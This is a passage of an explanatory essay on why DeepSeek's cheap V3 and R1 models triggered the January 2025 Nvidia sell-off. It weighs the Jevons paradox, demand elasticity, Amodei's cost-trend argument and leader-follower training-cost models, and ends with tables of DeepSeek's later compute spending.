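Nvidia's shares fell 17%, so they had to rise about 20% to recover. McKenna (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff*, reported that they had regained more than 6% by the afternoon of 28 January. On 18 February they traded above their price before the sell-off, and The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic over. They then slumped again, to just above $94 in April, which Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* attributed to American trade restrictions, Chinese competition and a wider fall in technology stocks. In June they closed at $154.31, their first record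 since 6 January, according to Leswing's *Nvidia shares hit record*. Because the April slump had several causes, the three weeks to 18 February are a better measure of how long the DeepSeek losses lasted than the time to the June record.

### Why did investors wait a month?

DeepSeek published V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million on 26 December, 32 days before the sell-off. It released R1 on 20 January without giving a training cost for it, so the figure that alarmed investors was the earlier one for V3.

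AI stocks rose after R1's release, rallying on 22 January after President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture that planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. On 24 January, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company would invest up to $65 billion that year.

The main change over the following weekend was that many more people heard of DeepSeek. Its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart on Sunday 26 January. According to *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper from Singapore Management University, Google searches for the company in the United States jumped when R1 came out, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes interest among machine-learning researchers as soon as R1 came out and a public reaction that peaked a week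 later.

R1 was also not the first cheap reasoning model. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month earlier at a lower price. It beat R1 on the only three benchmarks Google published, but it attracted none of the excitement. Patel and colleagues suggested that Google had marketed it badly and that people were more surprised to see such a model come from China.

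Still, investors did learn something that week. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input to R1 and $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Anyone could check those prices, try the app or download the model. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the market reacted late because investors waited for adoption data and outside analyses. They had good reason to ignore a little-known company's claim about its costs until others had tested the product. But the low price was weaker evidence of low costs than it appeared, since Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was making no money on R1 to gain market share.

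### Were the shares simply too expensive?

High valuations probably made the fall larger, because when a stock's price depends on many years of rapid growth, a small doubt about that growth can lower the price a lot. Nvidia's stock had risen from under $20 to over $140 in less than two years, and analysts told McKenna that a correction was probably overdue.

The figures in Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%, Outpace Semiconductor Rout* fit this explanation. Five of the seven companies had traded throughout 2023 and 2024, so their gains for the two years can be combined.

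| Company | Value at end of 2024, as a multiple of value at start of 2023 | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv (power and cooling equipment) | 8.3 | −29.9% |
| Vistra (electricity) | 5.9 | −28.3% |
| Comfort Systems (building systems) | 3.7 | −25.7% |
| Arista (network equipment) | 3.6 | −22.4% |
| Constellation (electricity) | 2.6 | −21.0% |

Among the companies Benzinga picked, the stocks that had gained more also lost more. But Benzinga picked only companies that fell by more than 20%, and Nvidia doesn't fit the pattern, with a roughly sevenfold gain and a 17% loss. High valuations also can't explain why the shares fell that day, because they had been just as expensive the week before.

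Tariffs are a less convincing explanation. Investors were worried about President Trump's trade plans that month, but a tariff scare would normally hurt companies across the economy, and most stocks rose. Zhao scored companies on how often their executives had mentioned tariffs, instead of AI, in calls with investors, and found that these scores did not predict returns in the days after R1's release. The test covered companies that might use AI and left out the chip makers, so it only partly answers the question.

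### Did investors react to cost or to competition?

Event studies compare a stock's return around the time of a news event with the return expected from the wider market's movements. Zhao made this comparison for the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and found that AI developers and their hardware suppliers returned 4.6% less than expected. This shortfall is much smaller than Nvidia's loss on Monday 27 January, partly because the period also includes the Stargate rally and Tuesday's rebound.

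Companies likely to use AI did better. Zhao found that those whose executives had talked most about generative AI in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2% relative to the rest, worth about $200 billion across 733 companies. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money, which is consistent with investors expecting AI to become cheaper for its users. This suggests that part of the value chip makers lost went to companies that use AI, though the amount was only about a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

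Taboga compared the sell-off with the market's reaction to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Like R1, K3 came close to the best American models. But its prices were also close to theirs, and Moonshot made no comparable claim about cheap training. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both cases, but Nvidia fell only 4.6% after K3. Two rival Chinese developers fell the most, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%.

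The contrast suggests that in January 2025 investors were reacting mainly to DeepSeek's costs. A new competitor alone would have been bad for other developers, but not obviously for the company that sells chips to all of them. Taboga doesn't take the comparison as proof of cause, because both periods fell in an earnings season and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

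### The investors' argument

Until then, the case for buying AI suppliers had been that "more spending led to better outcomes for AI models", as an analyst put it in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek could derail that case for the whole supply chain, which depended on high spending by a handful of companies. The argument for selling had three premises:

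1. DeepSeek trained a model close to the frontier for very little money.
2. The leading laboratories could use the same methods to do their own work with far fewer chips.
3. Total demand for chips would therefore fall.

The first premise is true of V3's final training run but not of its development, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars. The second depends on whether methods that worked for a follower would save a leader just as much. Even if both were entirely true, the third would not follow, because it also depends on the world wanting a fixed amount of AI and buying only as many chips as that amount requires.

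### The Jevons paradox

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disputed the third premise on the day of the sell-off. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that AI use would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, made the same argument and said the markets were "getting it wrong". Analysts at Bank of America also made the argument, in a note quoted by Fortune (2025).

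In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the common hope that better steam engines would make Britain's coal last longer, calling it "a confusion of ideas", according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025). Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) explains the reasoning. An engine that burns less coal makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for turning wheels and buy more engines. This always offsets some of the coal saved, and if there are enough new uses, total coal consumption rises.

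For AI, chips take the place of coal and answers take the place of wheel turns. Whether chip use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new method lets each chip do ten times as much AI work, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If the elasticity is always e, a tenfold fall in price multiplies the amount of work that customers buy by 10^e. They pay a tenth as much for each unit, so their total spending changes by a factor of

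10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e−1)

The number of chips needed changes by the same factor, because each unit of work now takes a tenth of the chip time.

| Elasticity (e) | AI work bought | Spending, and chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls to 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | Rises to 316% |

Use grows in all three cases, but chip makers gain only if e is greater than 1. Nadella's prediction that use would soar could therefore come true even if Nvidia's sales fell by two thirds.

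A share price reflects the chances of different outcomes, so investors could mark Nvidia down 17% without being certain that chip spending would collapse. If Nvidia's value is proportional to that spending, a 25% chance that spending falls to 32% of its previous level, and a 75% chance that nothing changes, gives an expected loss of 17%. But this leaves out the possibility that Nadella was right and spending would rise. If the only possible elasticities were 0.5 and 1.5, a 17% fall would have required investors to put the chance of the lower one at about 82%. The sell-off was therefore reasonable only for someone who thought a Jevons effect very unlikely.

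### Is demand for AI elastic enough?

Nobody making the Jevons argument that week estimated the elasticity, and most of them stood to gain from the argument. Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said in February that investors had misread DeepSeek (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). The Clark Center considered it questionable, at best, that demand would grow enough.

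On 31 January, Patel and colleagues wrote that the paradox was "overhyped" but closer to reality than the fear of a chip surplus, because DeepSeek's models had already pushed up the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. One likely reason is that anyone could run R1, but doing so took a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. Rising rents are good evidence of demand that week, but they can't show whether it would last or outweigh any savings by the big laboratories, which plan their purchases much further ahead.

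Researchers later tried to measure how AI use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026) compares models and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That implies an elasticity of about 0.06, at which a tenfold fall in price would cut spending by almost 90%. But cheaper models are often worse, so the comparison understates the effect of price. The same study describes a few capable models, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose low prices seem to have led developers to use them for many more tasks.

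Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided most of this problem. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, so the researchers could track daily changes in each seller's price for an identical product. They estimated an elasticity just above 1. At 1.1, for example, a tenfold fall in price would raise spending by 26%. However, a seller that cuts its price also takes customers from other sellers, which does not increase total demand. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and the researchers concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run.

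These estimates support the investors' decision to sell, but only over short periods. A developer can switch sellers in a day, while designing a product that would have been too expensive at last year's prices takes months or years. Jevons was writing about decades of new uses for steam power. Neither study measures the long-run elasticity, which matters most for a share price.

### Spending since the sell-off

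Demand for chips did not fall. According to Taboga's figures, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on the OpenRouter marketplace grew about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 was released to 58 trillion in July 2026, although some of that growth came from OpenRouter itself becoming more popular.

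The biggest technology companies kept investing. Just after the sell-off, McKenna cited a forecast that their capital spending could reach $200 billion in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $410 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported their plans for the year.

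| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion |

The total is about 1.8 times what the four companies spent in 2025. It includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth.

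Investors who sold on 27 January because they expected chip sales to shrink were wrong about the next two years. Taboga calls the outcome the "Jevons paradox in practice", but the evidence for that is weaker. The paradox is about people buying more of something because it has become cheaper, but AI also became much better over the same period, and people will pay for a better product even if its price stays the same. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Customers kept moving to newer, more capable models. Models that reason at length or carry out long tasks also use far more tokens per request. Spending could have grown for these reasons even if the price elasticity of demand was below 1.

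### Why higher spending does not settle the matter

Companies build data centres before they know how much customers will pay to use them, so capital spending reflects what executives expect. In January 2025 investors were questioning those expectations. Executives then spent more, which shows that they disagreed with the investors. The increase is good evidence about Nvidia's sales but much weaker evidence about whether the data centres will earn back their cost.

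It also doesn't show that the spending was necessary. Each company has reason to fear that a rival with more chips will build a better model or serve customers faster. If all four double their budgets for that reason, their relative positions may not change. Nobody can observe, either, whether their budgets would have grown faster or more slowly if DeepSeek had never released V3 and R1.

Digitopoly distinguishes two panics that week, one over chip suppliers' future sales and the other over the value of the data centres their customers were building. The Jevons paradox, if it holds, addresses only the first. If the equipment bought in 2025 lasts five years on average, the four companies need to earn about $82 billion a year from it to recover the $410 billion, before paying for electricity, staff or the next generation of chips. Heavy use won't guarantee that income if competition keeps prices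 close to costs. The Clark Center warned in 2025 that technology companies' valuations assumed something like monopoly profits from AI, and that DeepSeek pointed to a much more competitive market. Nvidia's recovery did not remove that worry, which some investors were raising again in the autumn of 2026.

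## Does catching up cheaply mean that leading is cheap?

Catching up cheaply does not mean that leading is cheap. Methods and chips keep improving, so a laboratory that reaches a level of capability late pays less than the first one did. Leaders can use the same improvements to build something better, and so far they have also spent more each year. V3's low cost mostly showed what it would cost to repeat the last frontier model, but the investors who sold Nvidia's shares took it as a sign of what the next one would cost. This argument is weaker when a follower finds a method that the leaders don't have.

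### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to the market panic within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Models get better as developers spend more on training them, and he illustrated this with a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A new technique that doubles what a given amount of computing achieves would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times and very occasionally about 10 times. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year.

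A laboratory that had planned to spend $10 million can use such an improvement to train the same model for $5 million. Or it can still spend $10 million and get what $20 million would have bought before, which on Amodei's curve is a model that solves about 46% of the tasks. Amodei argued that laboratories choose the better model, because a more intelligent system is worth so much more, and that only their funds limit how much they spend. The cost of training a given model can therefore fall quickly while training budgets rise.

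Amodei thought V3 fitted this pattern. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched in DeepSeek's tests, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions. By his account, V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older at a good deal less cost, which was roughly in line with the usual trend. The difference, he said, was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

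Amodei had an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and needed investors to pay for ever-larger training runs. The essay's stated purpose was to defend American export controls on chips, which would look less useful if a laboratory could lead with few chips. He also gave no exact cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests to argue that it was better than V3. But he accepted DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million and called V3's engineering innovative.

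### Do the numbers support him?

If "a few" tens of millions means $30 million, V3's final run cost 5.4 times less than Sonnet's. At a fourfold fall each year, costs would drop by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in seven to ten months. If the two models were equally good, V3 was therefore cheaper than the trend predicts.

Amodei did not think they were. He judged that V3 was behind by about a factor of two, meaning that DeepSeek would have needed twice the effective compute to match Sonnet. With that allowance, the trend predicts a model 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, and V3 fits. (Amodei himself got a factor of eight, because he assumed that costs had already fallen three- to fourfold. At his own rate that takes nine and a half months to a year.)

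The conclusion depends heavily on the allowance. A 5.4-fold saving over eight and a half months is equivalent to an 11-fold fall per year. Taking out the factor of two reduces that to a fourfold fall per year, which matches Amodei's trend. The conclusion also depends on the guess that Sonnet cost $30 million. If it cost $20 million, V3 was slightly more expensive than the trend predicts, and if it cost $50 million, V3 was clearly cheaper. Amodei's numbers are compatible with an ordinary improvement, but they don't justify his stronger statement that DeepSeek was on trend at best and probably not even that.

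GPT-4, which Sam Altman said cost more than $100 million, provides another check. V3 came out 21 months later, was a better model and cost about one-eighteenth as much, so the cost fell at least 5.2-fold a year. That is faster than Amodei's trend, but it is the same kind of decline.

Amodei also claimed that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, but this depends on the laboratory. SemiAnalysis's estimate works out to about $640 million a year for DeepSeek. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. But OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion in 2024, roughly ten times the DeepSeek estimate.

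### A model of leaders and followers

A simple calculation shows how catching up can get cheaper while leading gets more expensive. Suppose a leader pays C to reach some level of capability first. The cost of that capability then falls g-fold a year, while the leader's spending on its newest model grows s-fold a year. After t years:

follower's cost of matching the old model = C × g^(−t)

leader's cost of its newest model = C × s^t

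Suppose a leader trains a model for $100 million, the cost of matching that model falls fourfold each year, and the leader's spending on new models grows 2.5-fold each year. A follower 18 months behind would match the original model for $100 million ÷ 4^1.5, or $12.5 million, which is an eighth of the original cost. By then the leader would be spending $100 million × 2.5^1.5, or about $395 million. The difference wouldn't show that the leader was wasting its money, because the $395 million would be paying for a better model.

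The follower's bill changes a great deal with the lag and with the rate at which costs fall.

| Follower's lag | Follower's cost, g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 10 | Leader's newest model, s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $58 million | $50 million | $32 million | $158 million |
| 1 year | $33 million | $25 million | $10 million | $250 million |
| 18 months | $19 million | $12.5 million | $3.2 million | $395 million |
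| 2 years | $11 million | $6.3 million | $1 million | $625 million |

If the cost of training a model to a given capability falls fourfold a year, a developer that follows six months later still pays half the original price. To pay much less, it would have to wait longer, or methods would have to improve unusually fast.

Dividing one of the two formulas by the other shows that a leader t years ahead outspends the follower by a factor of (g × s)^t. With g = 4 and s = 2.5, that factor is 10^t, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is one year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind. To stay one year behind, the follower has to increase its spending 2.5-fold a year, as the leader does. If its budget stays fixed, its models keep improving, but it falls about five months further behind each year.

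The model assumes that the leader's budget grows but doesn't show that the leader needs it to. If the leader held its spending at $100 million, better methods and chips would still make its newest run eight times as effective after 18 months, compared with about 32 times if spending also grew. The frontier would still advance, though more slowly, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate without larger experiments.

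Several other simplifications matter:

- The prices cover final runs, not development, and a follower also needs engineers who can make the cheaper methods work.
- The rate g is the same for everyone, but a follower can learn only from what others publish or from what it discovers itself. Training on the leader's outputs can lower its costs further.
- The best model need not be the most expensive one. By Epoch AI's estimate, the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, while Anthropic made one of the best models of 2024 for a few tens of millions.
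- Effective compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because two models that cost the same may be good at different things.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described the same mechanism more than a year before V3. They broke the link between money and performance into two steps. Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce:

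performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed amount of money buys more performance. The terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in two corresponding ways, as the fall in computing needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of computing.

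Pilz and his co-authors imagined a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. At first, none of them can build a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company and finally the individual. But by the time the individual has X, the large investor has used the same improvements to build a more capable model that the other two can't afford.

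Training costs since GPT-3 show both effects. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Pilz and colleagues note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, which illustrates the access effect. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own spending rose. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, which implies that OpenAI's training bill had grown about 2.8-fold a year. V3 illustrates the performance effect, because its final run cost only about a fifth more than GPT-3's had in 2020 and produced a far better model.

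Leaders can lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, because they cannot improve further and followers catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so better ones are worth little. Some uses also don't need better performance. A voice control that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from a model that recognises rare words. For such uses, V3's low price would mean that nobody needed to spend more. But even a small lead can be worth a lot where the aim is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or in court.

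The access effect looks stronger if budgets are assumed constant than it has been in practice, because leaders have raised their spending much faster than smaller developers. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost no such details about GPT-4. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its methods, so OpenAI and Anthropic can learn more from V3 than DeepSeek can learn from GPT-4o or Claude. It also published V3's weights, so another company can use the model without paying for any pretraining.

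### How fast do costs fall?

By most older estimates, the computing needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of between 1.7 and 4 each year. Amodei cites 2020 work from OpenAI, where he then worked, that found a factor of about 1.68 for image recognition. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects later estimates. In language models, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Chips also became cheaper, with performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Multiplying the two rates gives a fourfold yearly fall in training costs, the same as Amodei's guess.

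The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the halving time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly fall by a factor of between 1.8 and 6.3 before any saving on chips. Much of the measured gain also appears only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the improvement over about a decade was thousands-fold for frontier models but could be as little as 20-fold for very small ones.

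Some recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes progress in catching up from progress at the frontier. It examines how much computing later models needed to reach capabilities that earlier models already had. Across the trends, that amount fell by a mean of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold. One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that the article's estimate was too high but that a threefold fall was too low. Estimates based only on pretraining leave out distillation and better post-training, both of which help followers.

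| What fell | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) | Tadepalli |
| Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | Tadepalli |
| Compute for using open models, at a fixed science score | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | Tadepalli |
| Training compute for catching up | 20-fold (2 to 200) | MIRI |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. But it warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift the estimates by almost a factor of ten. It adds that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms, which would matter for followers because good training data can come from a leader's models.

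If catching up gets 20 times cheaper each year, a follower 18 months behind would pay only about $1.1 million to match a $100 million model. But that rate would not necessarily apply to leaders, because a follower knows that the result is possible, can see which approaches worked and can sometimes train on the leader's answers.

### Prices of use are a different quantity

The best-known current figure is for what customers pay. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. For example, on 31 January 2025 OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model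 matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

The price fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge extra while it is the only one offering a capability, and that competition then removes the premium. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins rather than better methods.

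Using the 13-fold figure as g in the model would be a mistake. At that rate, matching a $100 million model after 18 months would cost about $2.1 million, a sixth of what the fourfold rate gives. But the price of using a model and the cost of training it can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which makes training more expensive but each answer cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Developers can also make a cheap model by distilling an expensive one, so the low price still depends on a costly training run.

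Removing some of these influences brings the figures much closer together. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked only at open models, where competition keeps prices near costs, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, close to the estimates for pretraining.

### How fast do leaders' bills grow?

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their estimate covered chips, servers, networking, energy and staff. The example's rate of 2.5 comes from about that period. Growth has since been faster, and by November 2026 Epoch AI put it at 3.5-fold a year for frontier models. That is consistent with its other figures, since training compute has grown fivefold a year and the compute a dollar buys has grown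 1.49-fold a year, which implies that costs have grown about 3.4-fold a year.

At this higher rate, the leader in the example pays about $655 million after 18 months instead of $395 million. The follower still pays $12.5 million to match the old model. But a follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader is now about ten and a half months behind instead of a year.

Companies' total computing budgets have grown at similar rates. You calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's has risen about threefold a year. These budgets also pay for answering users' questions, so they don't measure training costs alone.

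Amodei predicted in January 2025 that laboratories would put their savings into larger models. The growth since then fits his prediction but doesn't show that they had to use the savings this way.

### What did other cheap models build on?

R1 drew attention to a series of models with even lower reported costs. The cheapest came from universities. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1 ten days before R1, and others at Berkeley released TinyZero a few days after it. A team led from Stanford released s1 at the end of January. MiniMax published M1 in June 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking that November.

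| Model | Reported cost | What the developers started from | What the model matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Under $450 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and 17,000 examples, mostly answers from another Alibaba model | OpenAI's o1-preview on some mathematics and programming tests |
| s1 | 7 GPU hours, or $14 at $2 an hour | Qwen2.5 32B and 1,000 solutions from a Google model | o1-preview on competition mathematics |
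| TinyZero | Under $30 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B | R1-Zero's way of learning, on simple number puzzles |
| MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | MiniMax's own 456-billion-parameter model | R1 on competition mathematics |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million, unofficially | A design close to V3's | GPT-5 on some tests of web research |

Sky-T1 and s1 are extreme cases of the access effect. Alibaba had pretrained the base model on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's pretraining. It would have cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's price per operation. For s1, the Stanford team spent $14 training this model on solutions that a Google model had written. Their result usefully shows that a strong base model needs very few examples to start reasoning at length, but not that anyone could make such a model for $14.

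Both models also matched only some of o1-preview's abilities, trailing it on graduate-level science questions. By the time they appeared, OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with the full o1 and announced o3. On the 2024 AIME, s1 solved about 57% of the problems, compared with R1's 79.8%.

TinyZero was a narrower test of whether the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero would work on a small scale. Its developers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The model learned to try out solutions and check them. A model with half a billion parameters did not, which fits DeepSeek's experience that the method needs a capable base model. TinyZero did not come near a frontier model in general ability.

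MiniMax's $534,700 covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s, so it should be compared with R1's $294,000 rather than V3's $5.6 million. Before that stage, MiniMax had trained its base model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens. Since the model has 46 billion active parameters, this extra training would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $3.4 million at V3's cost per FLOP, roughly six times the published figure. Neither amount includes the base model's original pretraining. M1 scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, above the January version of R1 but below the improved version DeepSeek had released in May.

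Kimi K2 Thinking is the hardest case for Amodei's argument. The $4.6 million figure came from an unnamed source quoted by CNBC, and Moonshot said it was not an official number and that research and experiments were a major part of the cost. Still, the figure is plausible for a final training run. K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That takes about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $4.8 million at V3's price per operation.

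OpenAI had released GPT-5 only three months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by about 30% in three months, so a rival to GPT-5 at $4.6 million would be on trend only if GPT-5's final run had cost about $6.5 million. That would be very little for a company whose previous large model cost around $390 million. Moonshot must have been much more efficient than the trend, or its model must have been further behind GPT-5 overall than the tests of web research suggest. Both are probably partly true. Moonshot also used DeepSeek's published design, so it did not have to develop its own.

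### Can a follower's methods move the frontier?

The calculation assumes that leaders discover things and followers repeat them, but R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, doesn't fit this well. Amodei does not mention it in his essay, and says that R1 essentially replicated o1. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader asked whether he was deliberately playing R1-Zero down, and pointed out that the team behind ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, considered it much more important than R1. OpenAI may already have known the method, since o1 also relied on reinforcement learning, but had not published it, so DeepSeek's result was new knowledge for everyone outside a few companies.

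A follower's discovery can also help leaders make better models. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a technique that doubles efficiency. Matching an old model then costs half as much, and a leader that adopts the technique gets twice the effective compute from its next run. Amodei wrote that American and Chinese laboratories would soon use DeepSeek's innovations in multi-billion-dollar models. A laboratory with a small budget can therefore advance the frontier, which supports part of the efficiency claim. But the best-funded laboratory still has the best model, because it applies the same technique with more compute.

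To take the lead, the follower needs an improvement that the leader lacks, large enough to offset its smaller budget. At the rates in the example, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's money needs a tenfold advantage. By Amodei's account, improvements of that size are very rare, and several smaller ones would have to add up while the leader found none of its own. The follower would also have to keep them secret. DeepSeek published its methods, so any advantage over the leaders was likely to be brief.

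Budgets matter much less when a new kind of training has just appeared. In early 2025 every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. A laboratory with a good base model could compete on this kind of training even if a rival had a hundred times its money. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would end quickly as companies raised their spending on the new training to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But if new kinds of training keep appearing, followers will keep getting such opportunities.

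Rankings of released models since then don't show the leaders pulling steadily away. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and American and Chinese models then traded places at the top several times. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%. A small difference in score can reflect a large difference in computing, because each further point usually takes more effort than the last, and rankings leave out models that companies keep for internal use. Still, the frequent changes at the top suggest that a larger budget doesn't guarantee a secure lead.

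## What has DeepSeek had to spend since?

DeepSeek's final training runs have stayed cheap, but running the company has become expensive. The main run for V4 Pro, its 2026 flagship, comes to about $16 million when priced the same way as V3. Yet DeepSeek reportedly spent about $1.6 billion on computing in the first seven months of 2026, and it has raised about $22 billion. Its models still trail the best American ones, and taking the lead would presumably have cost more.

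### V4 took three times as much computing as V3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the sizes of the models and their training data. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the rule of six operations per active parameter per token and V3's cost per operation.

| | V3 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
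|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining cost | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $15.7 million |

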